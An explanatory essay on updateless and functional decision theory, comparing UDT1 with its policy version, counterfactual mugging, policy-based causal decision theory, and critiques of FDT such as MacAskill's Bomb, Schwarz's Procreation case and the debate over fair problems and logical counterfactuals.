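Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) began as an action version and became a policy version because of a coordination failure. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out both. In the original, UDT1, an algorithm that receives input X gives each possible output Y the score

EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

E is a possible complete history of the world, and U(E) is its utility. M(X, Y, E) is the probability of that history if the algorithm were to return Y on input X. Dai calls M the "mathematical intuition" and doesn't specify how it works. As in FDT, the input only determines which output to vary. LessWrong's reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* describes UDT1 as EDT with the observations dropped. FDT instead intervenes on a graph.

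LessWrong illustrates the failure with a coin. Someone tosses it, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. The payoffs are the same whichever way the coin lands:

| | Would choose $20 on tails | Would choose $10 on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses $20 on heads | $20 | $0 |
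| Chooses $10 on heads | $0 | $10 |

Suppose the agent sees heads and thinks that it would have chosen $20 on tails with probability r. If it treats the two choices as independent, choosing $20 has an expected value of 20r and choosing $10 has an expected value of 10(1 − r), so it chooses $10 whenever r is below one third. So an agent that expects to choose $10 does choose it. The policy version compares all four pairs of choices and always takes the $20.

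An agent could escape this trap by assuming that its two choices must match, but that assumption doesn't always hold. *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*, where Dai exposed the bug, describes a game in which it fails. Two identical agents receive different inputs, 1 and 2. Each must output A or B without communicating, and they succeed only if their outputs differ. Assuming that they would answer alike helped the twins in the prisoner's dilemma, but agents who assume this here expect to fail whatever they do. If they instead treat their outputs as unrelated, neither letter looks better, so if both break ties by choosing the earlier letter, they both output A and fail.

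One could give the agents beliefs under which they succeed, such as certainty that input 2 produces B. But whoever supplied those beliefs would already have solved the game. Dai's repair, UDT1.1, scores whole input-output mappings f:

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E)

Two mappings succeed, "A on 1, B on 2" and its reverse. Both agents run the same calculation and settle on the same mapping, then each looks up its own input in it. As McAllister notes, the calculation doesn't depend on the input, so an agent that remembers the result never has to repeat it.

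The action version can get stuck at any policy that no single change would improve. Taking $10 on both heads and tails is one such policy, because an agent that changed only its response to heads would get nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares expected the two versions to differ only in some problems with several agents, but the number of agents is not a reliable guide. The coin game and the transparent Newcomb problem both have one agent and a simulation of it, if the Newcomb predictor works by simulation. They differ because in the coin game the best response to each result depends on the agent's response to the other.

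### A thousand numbered agents

*FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) gives a larger example. A thousand agents share a deterministic decision procedure and can't communicate. Each can do nothing or pay $1 to volunteer. If anyone volunteers, everyone who didn't gets $1,000,000. Volunteers get nothing, and each agent cares only about its own payoff.

If the agents all observe the same things, they all act alike. Either everyone volunteers and loses $1, or nobody does and everyone gets $0, so no sensible theory recommends volunteering. If each agent instead learns its own serial number from 1 to 1,000 before choosing, CDT and EDT agents still don't volunteer. An agent that knows it is number 412 loses $1 by volunteering, whatever the others do, and can't lose anything by not volunteering.

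The policy version evaluates each policy before the agent takes its number into account. If a policy names one volunteer, an agent who might have any number expects

(999/1,000) × $1,000,000 − (1/1,000) × $1 ≈ $999,000

against $0 if nobody volunteers. Randomizing would be nearly as good. If the agents had independent dice and each volunteered with the best probability, about 0.69%, they would average about $992,100. They would lose the rest because several agents usually volunteer when one would do, and about one time in a thousand nobody does.

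It is less clear what the action version recommends, though loops suspects, without being sure, that it would never volunteer, because agents with different numbers make independent decisions. That follows if the agent treats its own number as settled. But the formula doesn't condition on the number, so agent 412 should consider what happens if its procedure outputs "volunteer" on input 412, as though it might have had any number. If no other number volunteers, that output raises its expected payoff by about $999,000. If another number does, it lowers the expected payoff by about $1,000, because the agent has a one in a thousand chance of being 412 and missing the million. It should therefore volunteer if it thinks there is more than about a 0.1% chance that nobody else will. Agents who all start with the same estimate then either all volunteer or all decline. An arrangement with exactly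 one volunteer would be stable, since no agent would have reason to change its output, but the action version has no way to select it.

Under the policy version, a thousand policies are equally good, one for each possible volunteer, and the FDT formula doesn't specify how to choose among them. The agents must all break the tie in the same way. Suppose some follow the rule "the lowest number volunteers" and the rest follow "the highest number volunteers". If agent 1 follows the second rule and agent 1,000 the first, each leaves the job to the other and nobody gets anything. The rule must also ignore the agent's own number, because if every agent broke ties in its own favour, nobody would volunteer. Identical agents meet both conditions if they break the tie while choosing the policy, before they look up their numbers.

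A reader who replied to loops doubted that a good theory must be able to pick an arbitrary favourite instead of tossing a coin. In this game, arbitrarily naming a volunteer is worth about $6,900 more per agent than randomizing.

An agent offered the chance to become an FDT agent after learning its number may have a selfish reason to decline. Suppose the shared rule picks number 17. Agent 17 loses $1 if it follows FDT, but would get $0 if it refused and nobody took its place. The other 999 agents have good reason to accept, and all 1,000 would have accepted before learning their numbers. FDT maximizes the average payoff over the numbers an agent might have had, even though one agent bears the whole loss.

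### Counterfactual mugging

Agent 17 pays for a benefit that it would have received only if it had been someone else. Counterfactual mugging reduces this to a single choice. In LessWrong's standard statement, a perfect predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin, which lands tails, and asks the agent for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if it had predicted that the agent would pay on tails.

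The two policies have these expected values before the toss:

Pay on tails: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

Refuse on tails: $0

FDT and UDT therefore recommend paying. The agent makes only one choice, so there is nothing to coordinate and the action and policy versions agree. CDT and EDT take the coin's result as given, so they recommend refusing. Unlike Dai's game, which tests whether an agent chooses its responses together, counterfactual mugging tests whether it sets aside what it has observed.

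Vladimir Nesov introduced the problem in *Counterfactual Mugging* and ruled out the easy reasons to pay. The agent hears of the game only after the coin has landed, so it had no chance to commit to paying beforehand. It will never meet Omega again. The coin would also land the same way in almost every parallel world, so the agent can't justify paying by supposing that another copy of it is collecting the $10,000.

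CDT and EDT agents would agree to pay if someone asked them early enough. LessWrong distinguishes two deadlines. Suppose that Omega makes its prediction by scanning the agent and running a copy. A CDT agent will commit to paying only before the scan, while its commitment can still affect the copy. Between the scan and the toss's result, it sees a commitment as an expected loss of $50 with no gain. An EDT agent will commit at any time until it learns the result, provided it thinks that its choice and the copy's go together. Both theories are thus dynamically inconsistent: an agent following either would bind itself in advance to do something it would refuse to do later. (As in Newcomb's problem, an agent that suspects it might be the copy has a further reason to pay.)

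A reply to *Counterfactual Mugging* makes the problem symmetrical. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 for certain, while one that never pays gets nothing. Ignoring the branch that didn't happen can therefore leave an agent with less money however the coin lands. But this doesn't settle the original problem, where the agent that sees tails never gets anything back.

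### Which prior should the agent use?

To compare policies before an observation, the agent needs probabilities that don't yet include it. In counterfactual mugging, let h be the probability of heads in that prior. Paying is better when

h × $10,000 > (1 − h) × $100

which means that h must exceed about 1%. Nearly any prior will do unless it already includes the result. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* raises the question of where the 0.5 in the usual calculation comes from. Someone who hears of the game in advance can take it from the fairness of the coin, but the agent facing Omega knows that the coin landed tails. One of the replies to Nesov's post draws the consequence: an agent built with a prior that leaves out heads altogether has no reason to pay.

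It also isn't obvious that an agent should choose its policy using the "prior before all observations". Another reader thought that one should do whatever one's past self would have committed to with perfect knowledge, then realized that perfect knowledge would include the result of the toss. The problem is harder if a distant digit of pi replaces the coin, because an agent that hasn't calculated the digit can assign probability 0.5 to its being even, but an ideal reasoner would never have been unsure of it.

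The prior can change the verdict even when it gives heads and tails equal probability. A reader replying to *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined "No-mega", which never asks for anything and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000. Paying is better only if p is below about 33%.

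Another reader made the natural reply that No-mega is no longer a serious possibility once Omega has appeared, but this relies on updating on Omega's appearance. An agent that refuses to update on the coin needs a reason to update on Omega. If it updates on neither, it has to estimate its prior probability of meeting each of them, and it may have no sensible basis for doing so.

The philosopher Christopher Meacham proposed judging policies by "ur-priors", the credences an agent should have with no evidence. In the Oxford thesis *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett objects that this discards too much evidence. Following Preston Greene, Barnett argues that an agent facing Newcomb's problem needs to reason from a point in time before the predictor studied it, but using all its current evidence. Philosophers also disagree about whether there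 is a single correct ur-prior.

Using present evidence works for Newcomb's problem with an opaque box. In counterfactual mugging, the agent's present evidence includes the fact that the coin landed tails. No choice of policy could have changed how a fair coin landed, so paying only loses the agent $100. But Barnett also wants an agent not to condition on certain observations made during its lifetime. To follow both instructions, the agent needs a rule for which observations its current credences may reflect, so it still faces the problem of choosing a prior.

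### Policy-based causal decision theory

Barnett's own proposal, policy-based causal decision theory (PCDT), keeps the idea of intervening on a policy but counts only physical causes:

EU(a) = Σₒ Cr(o | do(POLICY = π(D, a))) · U(o)

Cr is the agent's credence, o is an outcome, and π(D, a) means "be the kind of agent that takes action a in decision problem D". POLICY is the earliest physical thing that implements the agent's decision procedure. For a computer program, this is its original source code, even if someone first wrote it on a napkin. Like the updateless CDT that MacDermott and colleagues describe, PCDT one-boxes in Newcomb's problem. It also smokes in the smoking lesion problem, because the policy doesn't cause the lesion. Barnett admits that it is hard in general to distinguish the policy from the things that influence it.

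PCDT and FDT disagree about some prisoner's dilemmas between twins, which are agents that run the same algorithm. Suppose a professor writes a decision algorithm on a whiteboard and two students each build an agent that runs it. The writing on the whiteboard is the POLICY of both agents, so PCDT cooperates. Suppose instead that the professor writes only "Design an agent employing your favourite decision theory", and the students independently produce the same algorithm. Neither agent's policy causes the other's, so PCDT defects. FDT cooperates in both cases because the agents compute the same function, however they came to do so.

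The location of POLICY in time also matters. In the Retro Blackmail problem, from Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher has a copy of an agent's original source code. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 unless the agent pays $100, and will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. Before the researcher decides, the agent can modify itself to always refuse. A CDT agent won't, because it treats the probability b of an attack as fixed and prefers an expected loss of $100b to one of $150b. Soares and Fallenstein thought that a policy-based version of CDT would make the same mistake, because the researcher obtained the code before the agent could modify itself. Barnett replies that the original code already determines whether the agent will modify itself, and that POLICY represents this code. The policy-based agent therefore counts the effect on the researcher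 and modifies itself.

Barnett answers several objections to choosing policies at all. One is that an agent can't choose its policy because the policy does the choosing. But a policy is only a list of problems paired with actions, so an agent that can choose an action in a problem can choose among policies that differ in the action listed for that problem. Another objection is that asking what it would be like to have had a different policy changes the problem. Barnett replies that PCDT still recommends an act in the original problem and changes only how the agent evaluates it. This shows that the theory answers the right question, though a causal decision theorist can still reject the method of evaluation.

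A harder objection is that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. In a story from Parfit, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily crazy, so threats no longer work on him. Barnett agrees that the man should take the drug but denies that his later behavior is irrational, because it is part of the plan with the best outcome. A follower of PCDT would still need the drug, since the robber can't predict policies and needs visible proof.

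The most instructive objection concerns a gym, in an example that Barnett developed from a suggestion by the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent, but there is a $100 discount for anyone who preregistered last year. The agent can't remember whether it did, and gives this probability p. The best complete plan is to preregister and then join, for a gain of $50, so a theory that follows the best plan seems to recommend joining even if the agent almost certainly didn't preregister. CDT gives the more sensible answer. Joining is worth

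p × $50 + (1 − p) × (−$50) = $100p − $50

so the agent should join only if p is at least 0.5.

PCDT agrees with CDT here because it treats two policies as the same unless they recommend different actions in the present problem. Preregistering was a different choice, so the agent holds it fixed when comparing policies. Barnett argues that this isn't an arbitrary fix, because if the agent is truly unsure what it did last year, the policy it is now choosing didn't control that act.

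However, the same rule brings back the bug in UDT1. In Dai's game, an agent with input 1 would treat "A on 1, B on 2" and "A on 1, A on 2" as the same policy, although only the first succeeds. PCDT could avoid this by treating the game as one decision problem in which the agent chooses responses to both inputs. It would then need a principle that includes the response to input 2 but excludes last year's registration. Barnett's reply suggests including every choice that the agent's present procedure controls. Both of Dai's agents run that procedure, but an agent that is unsure whether it preregistered can't assume that the same procedure made that choice.

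## Is it rational to follow a policy into a loss one can see?

Defenders of functional decision theory (FDT) think it can be rational to follow a good policy into a loss one can see, but critics disagree. In the transparent Newcomb problem, the loss is only the $1,000 that an FDT agent leaves behind when it takes the million. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that leaving the money looks strange, but defend it with arguments from precommitment, the value of information and the utility that FDT agents achieve. Critics have replied to all three arguments and described cases in which an FDT agent knowingly gives up far more.

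### Precommitment

CDT and EDT agents would both bind themselves to one-box in the transparent problem if they had the chance early enough, just as they would bind themselves to pay in counterfactual mugging. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that an agent should one-box even if it never had that chance. The predictor responds to how the agent would act, so an agent that predictably acts as though it were bound gets the million without having to bind itself.

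They add that a correct theory of rationality should recommend its own use. CDT fails this test because a CDT agent that could rewrite itself would stop following CDT in future problems, though it would keep following CDT wherever a predictor had already made her forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares report that James Joyce, a prominent causal decision theorist, accepted in conversation that this inconsistency over time is rational.

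Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022), replies that binding oneself is different from deciding. When a bound agent reaches the boxes, it is in effect an automaton carrying out an earlier plan. It makes no choice there, so its behavior doesn't show what a free agent should choose. Binding oneself is worthwhile because it causes the predictor to fill the box, but an unbound agent who one-boxes later doesn't cause this. Schwarz concludes that a rational agent might end up one-boxing without ever rationally deciding to.

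This reply defeats the inference from "it would be good to bind oneself" to "one should act as though bound". It is less effective against the requirement that a theory endorse itself, since it is awkward if a theory implies that its followers should abandon it. But that implication is not a contradiction, since a person can have good reason to stop choosing well for a while, as did the man in Parfit's story who took a drug to make himself crazy.

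### The value of information

Economists commonly hold that a rational agent should never expect free information to leave it worse off, because it can always ignore what it learns. EDT violates this principle, since an EDT agent loses $979,000 on average by seeing what is in box B. An FDT agent that chooses a whole policy has no reason to avoid looking. The policies it compares include those that ignore the observation, so seeing only adds to its options.

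A causal decision theorist can answer that this is an argument against EDT, since a CDT agent averages $11,000 whether or not it can see into box B. A CDT agent would pay to avoid information in some other problems. For example, it would like to be known as someone who never opens letters, because the mechanical blackmailer would then leave it alone. But the harm there comes from how someone else responds to what the agent will know. Game theorists accept that information can hurt a player whose rivals know he has it, and the economists' principle assumes that nobody else reacts to what the agent knows.

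### Utility achieved

Yudkowsky and Soares think the other two arguments get their force from the argument from utility. They argue that agents who follow FDT get more of what they want, so parents should be glad to hear that their daughter follows it. If some other theory were correct, parents would have reason to hide the textbooks from her, because she might come to believe it and do worse.

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), replies that who does better depends on how one measures success. Schwarz had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the two kinds of agent fare as follows:

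| | Sees a full box | Payoff at a full box | Payoff at an empty box | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDT agent | 99% of the time | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| CDT agent | 1% of the time | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |

The CDT agent does at least as well as the FDT agent whether the box it sees is full or empty, but its average payoff is much lower because it rarely sees a full one. The question is whether to compare agents who see the same box contents or agents who face the same predictor.

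Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, defends comparing agents who face the same predictor. Greene likens a decision theorist to a pharmacist testing a drug, who must choose what to vary and what to hold fixed. An experimenter who varies the act and holds the contents of the boxes fixed finds that taking both boxes always adds $1,000. One who assigns the agents different decision theories before the predictor examines them finds that agents whose theories recommend one-boxing tend to earn $1 million. Both experiments measure causal effects. Greene concludes that people who disagree about Newcomb's problem disagree mainly about what to vary, not about how to define expected utility.

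MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, complains that Yudkowsky and Soares move between judging acts, agents and decision procedures without saying which they mean. Moral philosophers distinguish these. A rule consequentialist judges sets of rules by their consequences but acts by whether they conform to the best rules, so the right act may not have the best consequences. A causal decision theorist can likewise say that it is good to be disposed to leave the $1,000 behind but irrational to actually leave it. On this view, the daughter is lucky to be a one-boxer, though she chooses badly each time she sees a full box.

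### Bomb

MacAskill's main counterexample, Bomb, has the same structure as the transparent Newcomb problem but a much larger visible loss. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb that will burn the agent slowly to death if it takes that box. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that it would take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying that she had predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor, so taking Left can't protect its reputation or set an example.

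CDT and EDT agents pay the $100 and live. An FDT agent compares the two outputs that its decision function could give on seeing the bomb. Let D be the sum of money that would be as bad to lose as dying in this way. The expected losses are then:

Take Left: 10⁻²⁴ × D

Take Right: about $100

Left has the smaller expected loss whenever D is below $100 ÷ 10⁻²⁴, or $10²⁶. The world economy produces roughly $10¹⁴ a year, so FDT recommends Right only to someone who would give up about a trillion years of world output to avoid this death. Most people implicitly set D far lower. For example, anyone who would run a one in ten million risk of burning to death to save $100 puts D at $1 billion or less. FDT therefore recommends Left to practically everyone.

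Critics count this as a refutation because it violates a principle that MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent knows what state the world is in and what each act would lead to, it should choose the act with the best outcome. MacAskill thinks that any plausible theory must satisfy this principle, and that no verdict of CDT or EDT is as implausible as FDT's verdict in Bomb. The principle doesn't need complete certainty, so it can still apply even if nobody should be completely certain of anything. If D is $1 billion, an agent going by its present evidence should take Right if it thinks the chance that the bomb is real is more than one in ten million.

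However, FDT already violates Guaranteed Payoffs when the agent leaves $1,000 behind after seeing that the other box is full, or pays the driver after reaching the city. Someone who accepts those verdicts has given up the principle, so Bomb doesn't show that their view is inconsistent, but it does show how much an agent can lose by violating the principle.

FDT's verdict also depends on the predictor's extreme accuracy. If D is $1 billion, an FDT agent would take Right against any predictor who erred more than once in ten million cases, including one with the 99% accuracy of the predictor in Newcomb's problem. A reader replying to a defence of FDT pointed out that a little doubt about the set-up has the same effect. If, before seeing anything, the agent thought there was more than a one in ten million chance that the predictor would plant the bomb whatever the prediction was, a policy of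 taking Left would be too dangerous and FDT would recommend Right. In real life, nobody could be sure enough of a stranger's methods to take Left. This makes Bomb a poor guide to how FDT agents would behave in practice, but it doesn't answer MacAskill, who is entitled to stipulate that the agent has no such doubts.

MacAskill doesn't specify whether the simulated agent also saw the bomb and the note. If it didn't, the real agent's response to them didn't influence the prediction, and FDT recommends Right. The predictor also couldn't both forecast the final choice and always announce her forecast truthfully, because an agent could read the note and do the opposite. The calculation above avoids this problem by assuming that she forecast what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left and a note explaining it.

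### Could the agent be the simulation?

The pseudonymous writer Heighn agrees that FDT recommends Left but denies that the agent knows it will burn when it takes Left (*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, August 2025). The simulated agent saw the same bomb, so the agent can't tell whether it is the simulation. If it is, taking Left harms nobody and leads the predictor to leave the real box empty.

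Heighn compares this to a game with two identical rooms. Someone tosses a coin to decide which room you will wake up in, and then offers you a box. If you take it, you get $10,000 if the coin landed heads and are fined $100 if it landed tails, so taking it is worth $4,950 on average. Because the rooms are identical, you can't tell how the coin landed, so it is no use asking whether you should take the box if it landed tails. Heighn thinks critics make the same mistake when they ask what to do given that there is a bomb in Left.

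This defence covers only predictors who run simulations. One reader imagined a predictor who instead deduces the agent's choice by studying its brain. FDT still recommends Left, but the agent no longer has any particular reason to think it is simulated. Heighn's argument therefore can't be the general reason for FDT's recommendation.

Even if there is a simulation, an agent's doubt about whether it is the simulation or the real person doesn't by itself give it a reason to take Left. Suppose the agent cares about the real person and reasons causally. If it expects to take Right, then both the simulation and the real agent see a bomb, so it has about an even chance of being real. Taking Left would then bring a 50% risk of death for a 50% chance of saving $100, so it takes Right. If it expects to take Left, real agents hardly ever see a bomb, so it is almost certainly the simulation. Taking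 Right would then cause the predictor to plant a bomb that the real agent is expected to set off, so it takes Left. Either choice therefore looks best to an agent that expects to make it. Heighn gets a definite answer by treating the agent as both the simulation and the real person, making one decision for the two of them, but that is an assumption of FDT that the critics reject.

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, objects that if we stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, a conscious agent can know it isn't the simulation. This objection is weak because a simulation that matched the agent's reasoning would reach the same conclusion about itself. The blogger's better objection is that a self-interested simulation would have no reason to care what happens to the real agent.

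### Losses that the policy makes unlikely

Defenders also point out that an FDT agent would almost never see the bomb. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a 2026 reply to Bentham's Bulldog, recasts Bomb as a ransomware attack. An extortionist can encrypt a company's data and demand $100, but loses money if the company refuses, so it attacks only companies that it predicts will pay. A policy of refusing prevents almost every attack. Once in a trillion trillion times, the extortionist misjudges a company that would refuse, and the company loses its data. The post treats this loss as a rare failure of a policy that worked in all the other cases. It notes that critics judge the choice in the branch where the loss occurs, while defenders judge the policy as a whole, and doubts that the word "rational" settles which of them is right.

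MacAskill's predictor can make mistakes, so an agent with a policy of taking Left can still face a bomb. If the predictor were infallible, such an agent would never see one, and critics would have no actual loss to point to. The question is what the agent should do when the predictor has made a mistake. The improbability of this situation doesn't tell us how to act in it. People rarely win the lottery, but a winner should still think about what to do with the money. To justify taking Left, defenders also need the claim, which critics reject, that how one would act in a situation matters because it affects the chance of being in it.

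Schwarz illustrates the disagreement with a smaller demand. You have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet if you pay her $1. You will never be in such a position again. She is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not perfect. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing when she wrongly targets refusers less than once in a million cases. Schwarz calls this insane, because avoiding blackmail is no longer an option, but concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

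Bentham's Bulldog offers a more gruesome example. Everyone falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor with 99.9% accuracy wakes you only if she predicts that you will cut off your own leg thirty years later, for no benefit. Let W be the value of waking and L the cost of losing the leg. An FDT agent cuts off its leg if

0.999 × (W − L) > 0.001 × W

which holds whenever L is less than about 99.9% of W. This is Parfit's hitchhiker with a leg in place of the $1,000, except that the sleeper promised nothing. Someone who would pay the driver only to keep a promise can therefore keep the leg.

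### Procreation

FDT can also recommend a sacrifice because of a choice that someone else made. In Schwarz's Procreation case, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows they would make his life miserable, though he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output were "don't have children", there would be a significant chance that he had never been born.

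Schwarz gives no figures, but a simple model shows when the argument works. Let H be the value of the man's life without children and M its value with them, and count never existing as zero. Let s be the probability that he would never have been born if FDT's output were "don't". Then having children is worth M, and not having them is worth (1 − s) × H, so FDT recommends children when

s > 1 − M/H

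If children would make his life 30% less valuable, he should have them if s is more than 30%. But he has already been born, as has everyone else who faces this choice. A CDT agent with the same father stays childless and has a better life.

Heighn and the blogger omnizoid, who also writes as Bentham's Bulldog, debated the case in a series of posts in September 2023. Heighn objected that Procreation punishes people for following FDT rather than for what they decide, and proposed a parody in which the father followed CDT. Heighn claimed that in this version FDT agents stay childless and live happily, while CDT agents don't exist. But a father who followed CDT would have had no children, so the son wouldn't exist whichever theory he followed.

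omnizoid, in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* (2023), replied that the man could do better simply by following CDT, since he already exists. This is true if we change only the son's theory and leave the father as he was. If we instead change the theory of the whole family, FDT families continue, while a CDT family dies out as soon as someone faces the choice. The disagreement is again over what to vary. But changing the whole family's theory is hard to defend as a test of the son's choice, since nothing about the son had any influence on his father. Schwarz argues that FDT here goes beyond the idea that agents should have useful dispositions, because it counts what would follow if everyone who uses FDT decided differently.

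### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does best only in "fair" problems. They limit the claim because no theory can do best when a predictor rewards only the followers of some other rule, such as always picking the option that comes first in the alphabet. In a fair problem, the agent has accurate beliefs and the outcome depends only on its behavior in that problem. This excludes a predictor who scans people's brains and punishes anyone who follows CDT, as well as one who punishes people in one problem for how they would behave in another. Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor responds only to the choice she foresees.

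Yudkowsky and Soares have no formal definition of fairness. They explain that a problem can penalise one theory while appearing to respond only to actions. Suppose someone has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses, while CDT and EDT agents may win. This seems unfair, and the natural remedy is to compare the FDT agent's results with those of a CDT agent in a game that punishes people for acting like a CDT agent. But Yudkowsky and Soares know of no general way to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into an equivalent problem that is unfair to another.

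Schwarz tests the idea of fairness with a problem called Newcomb's Revenge. An agent can take an opaque box, or that box together with a transparent one holding $1,000. A demon has worked out what the agent would do in the ordinary Newcomb problem, and has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if the agent would two-box there. Every agent sensibly takes both boxes in the Revenge, but they don't all find the same amount. If the predictions are perfect, the payoffs are:

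| | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Would one-box in Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Would two-box in Newcomb's problem | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

FDT agents are one-boxers, so they do worse in the Revenge. Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated a case like this and called it unfair because it rewards people for what they would do in a different problem. Schwarz sees no difference between the Revenge and Newcomb's Problem, since the demon in each gives a million to people with a particular disposition, two-boxing in the Revenge and one-boxing in Newcomb's Problem.

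When the box is opaque, Newcomb's problem differs from the Revenge because the predictor predicts the choice the agent is making, while nothing the agent's decision function could output *for the Revenge* would change what is in the box. The transparent Newcomb problem is harder to classify. An agent who finds box B empty has lost the million because of how it would have responded to a full one, a response it never gets to make. If Yudkowsky and Soares want to call this problem fair, "behavior" has to include responses that the agent never makes. The Revenge differs only in that the response belongs to another problem, and where one problem ends and another begins depends partly on how they are described.

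For example, suppose that a demon tosses a fair coin and sets up Newcomb's problem on heads and the Revenge on tails. This is fair if we count it as a single problem, because the outcome depends only on the agent's behavior within it. One-boxing on heads averages $500,500 as a policy, and two-boxing averages $501,000. An FDT agent who understood the game would therefore two-box when told it was facing Newcomb's problem. An agent that expects to meet demons of both kinds should one-box in Newcomb's problem only if it is at least slightly more likely to face that problem than the Revenge.

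So FDT can allow for the Revenge if the agent thinks of it in advance. But this makes the claim that FDT wins all fair problems less impressive. If an agent's beliefs are accurate and its payoff depends only on its policy, then choosing the policy with the highest expected payoff must give the best average result. A causal decision theorist can agree with that and still deny that a choice should be judged by the average result of a policy.

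A reader replying to Schwarz objected that the Revenge is much rarer than Newcomb's problem. People often decide whether to trust someone by judging how they would behave once trusted, but hardly ever reward someone for being untrustworthy in a different situation. The objection is plausible, and it bears on which disposition is more useful in the real world.

### FDT as advice about commitments

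Several critics would accept FDT if it were a theory of what kind of agent to be. omnizoid calls it a fine account of what kind of agent to be, at least in many circumstances, but a terrible account of what it is wise to do. MacAskill prefers to judge acts, dispositions and decision procedures separately, each by its own causal effects. Schwarz describes how one might arrive at FDT from commitments. A person who doesn't know which predictors they will meet could resolve now to act, in every such problem, like the agents who do well in it. If they later faced the bomb, they would take Left because they had committed to it, and nobody would have to call the choice rational.

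This reading keeps most of FDT's appeal, but its recommendations sometimes differ from FDT's. A commitment can influence only predictions made after it. If the predictor in Bomb died before the agent made its resolution, and she based her forecast on what the agent was like then, a causal reasoner would have no reason to make the resolution cover her prediction. FDT makes no exception for earlier predictions, as long as they depend on the same decision function. The man in Procreation can't influence his father by committing to anything, so on the commitment reading he should stay childless. A person who resolves to burn to death in certain circumstances may also be psychologically unable to go through with it.

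Schwarz suggests that an engineer who wanted an agent to do well around predictors could also give a CDT agent different desires instead of using FDT. If a CDT agent cares as much about its twin's money as its own, it values mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma at $2,000,000, mutual defection at $2,000 and either mixed outcome at $1,001,000, so it should cooperate whatever the twin does. Similarly, an agent proud enough to value defying a blackmailer at more than $999,000 will refuse to pay $1,000 even to avoid losing $1,000,000. Such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks situations like that practically never arise, while Yudkowsky and Soares think they are common.

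### Facts and the meaning of "rational"

That disagreement is about facts, as are the questions of whether people can bind themselves to a policy by resolving to follow it and whether a given predictor simulates the people she studies. Evidence could in principle settle all of these. The average payoffs are a matter of arithmetic once someone has specified the problem, and both sides accept them.

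It is a separate question whether "rational" evaluates an act given present evidence or a policy from some earlier point of view. Bentham's Bulldog notes that FDT, CDT and EDT each get the most utility if we count utility the way that theory recommends. The blogger also knows of no academic decision theorist who accepts FDT, although the reply about ransomware came from someone who claims to be one, just barely. A count of supporters is weak evidence because the two camps may be answering different questions.

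One of omnizoid's readers proposed dropping the word "rational" and asking only what one wants to achieve. If the aim is to do well on average, the reader argued, FDT is the clear winner. But someone who faces the bomb without having made a commitment still has to take one of the boxes. It is too late for them to choose a better disposition, and advice on how to build an agent doesn't help them. If they care only about what happens to them from now on, the only benefit of taking Left is the $100, and they will die. FDT gives them a reason to take Left only if they also care about how they would have fared had the predictor not made a mistake.

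## Can the theory say what depends on an agent's decision procedure?

To apply functional decision theory, someone must first supply a model of what depends on the agent's decision procedure. In most of the problems so far, the model came from the description of the predictor, who had modelled the agent's decision function, so her forecast changed with its output. Nobody has a general method for building such a model when the description doesn't provide one. MacAskill thinks this leaves FDT's advice undefined even in Newcomb's problem, and Jessica Taylor argues that the counterfactuals FDT needs don't exist.

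### Supposing that a fixed computation came out differently

A deterministic program always gives the same output on a given input. If an FDT agent's decision function outputs "one-box" when it sees a full box, that is a mathematical fact, like 6288 + 1048 = 7336. To evaluate two-boxing, the agent has to suppose that the same function outputs "two-box" on the same input. A claim about what would then be true is a logical counterfactual. Philosophers also call it a counterpossible, because its "if" clause describes something impossible.

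An agent can easily overlook the impossibility while it is still deciding, since it doesn't yet know its actual output. Taylor's 2020 post *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* describes a robot that learns its source code is A and then takes action X. Later it runs A on the observations it had at the time, and A outputs X. The robot may still feel that it could have taken action Y. But if it had taken Y with the same code and the same observations, A would have returned something that it provably doesn't return.

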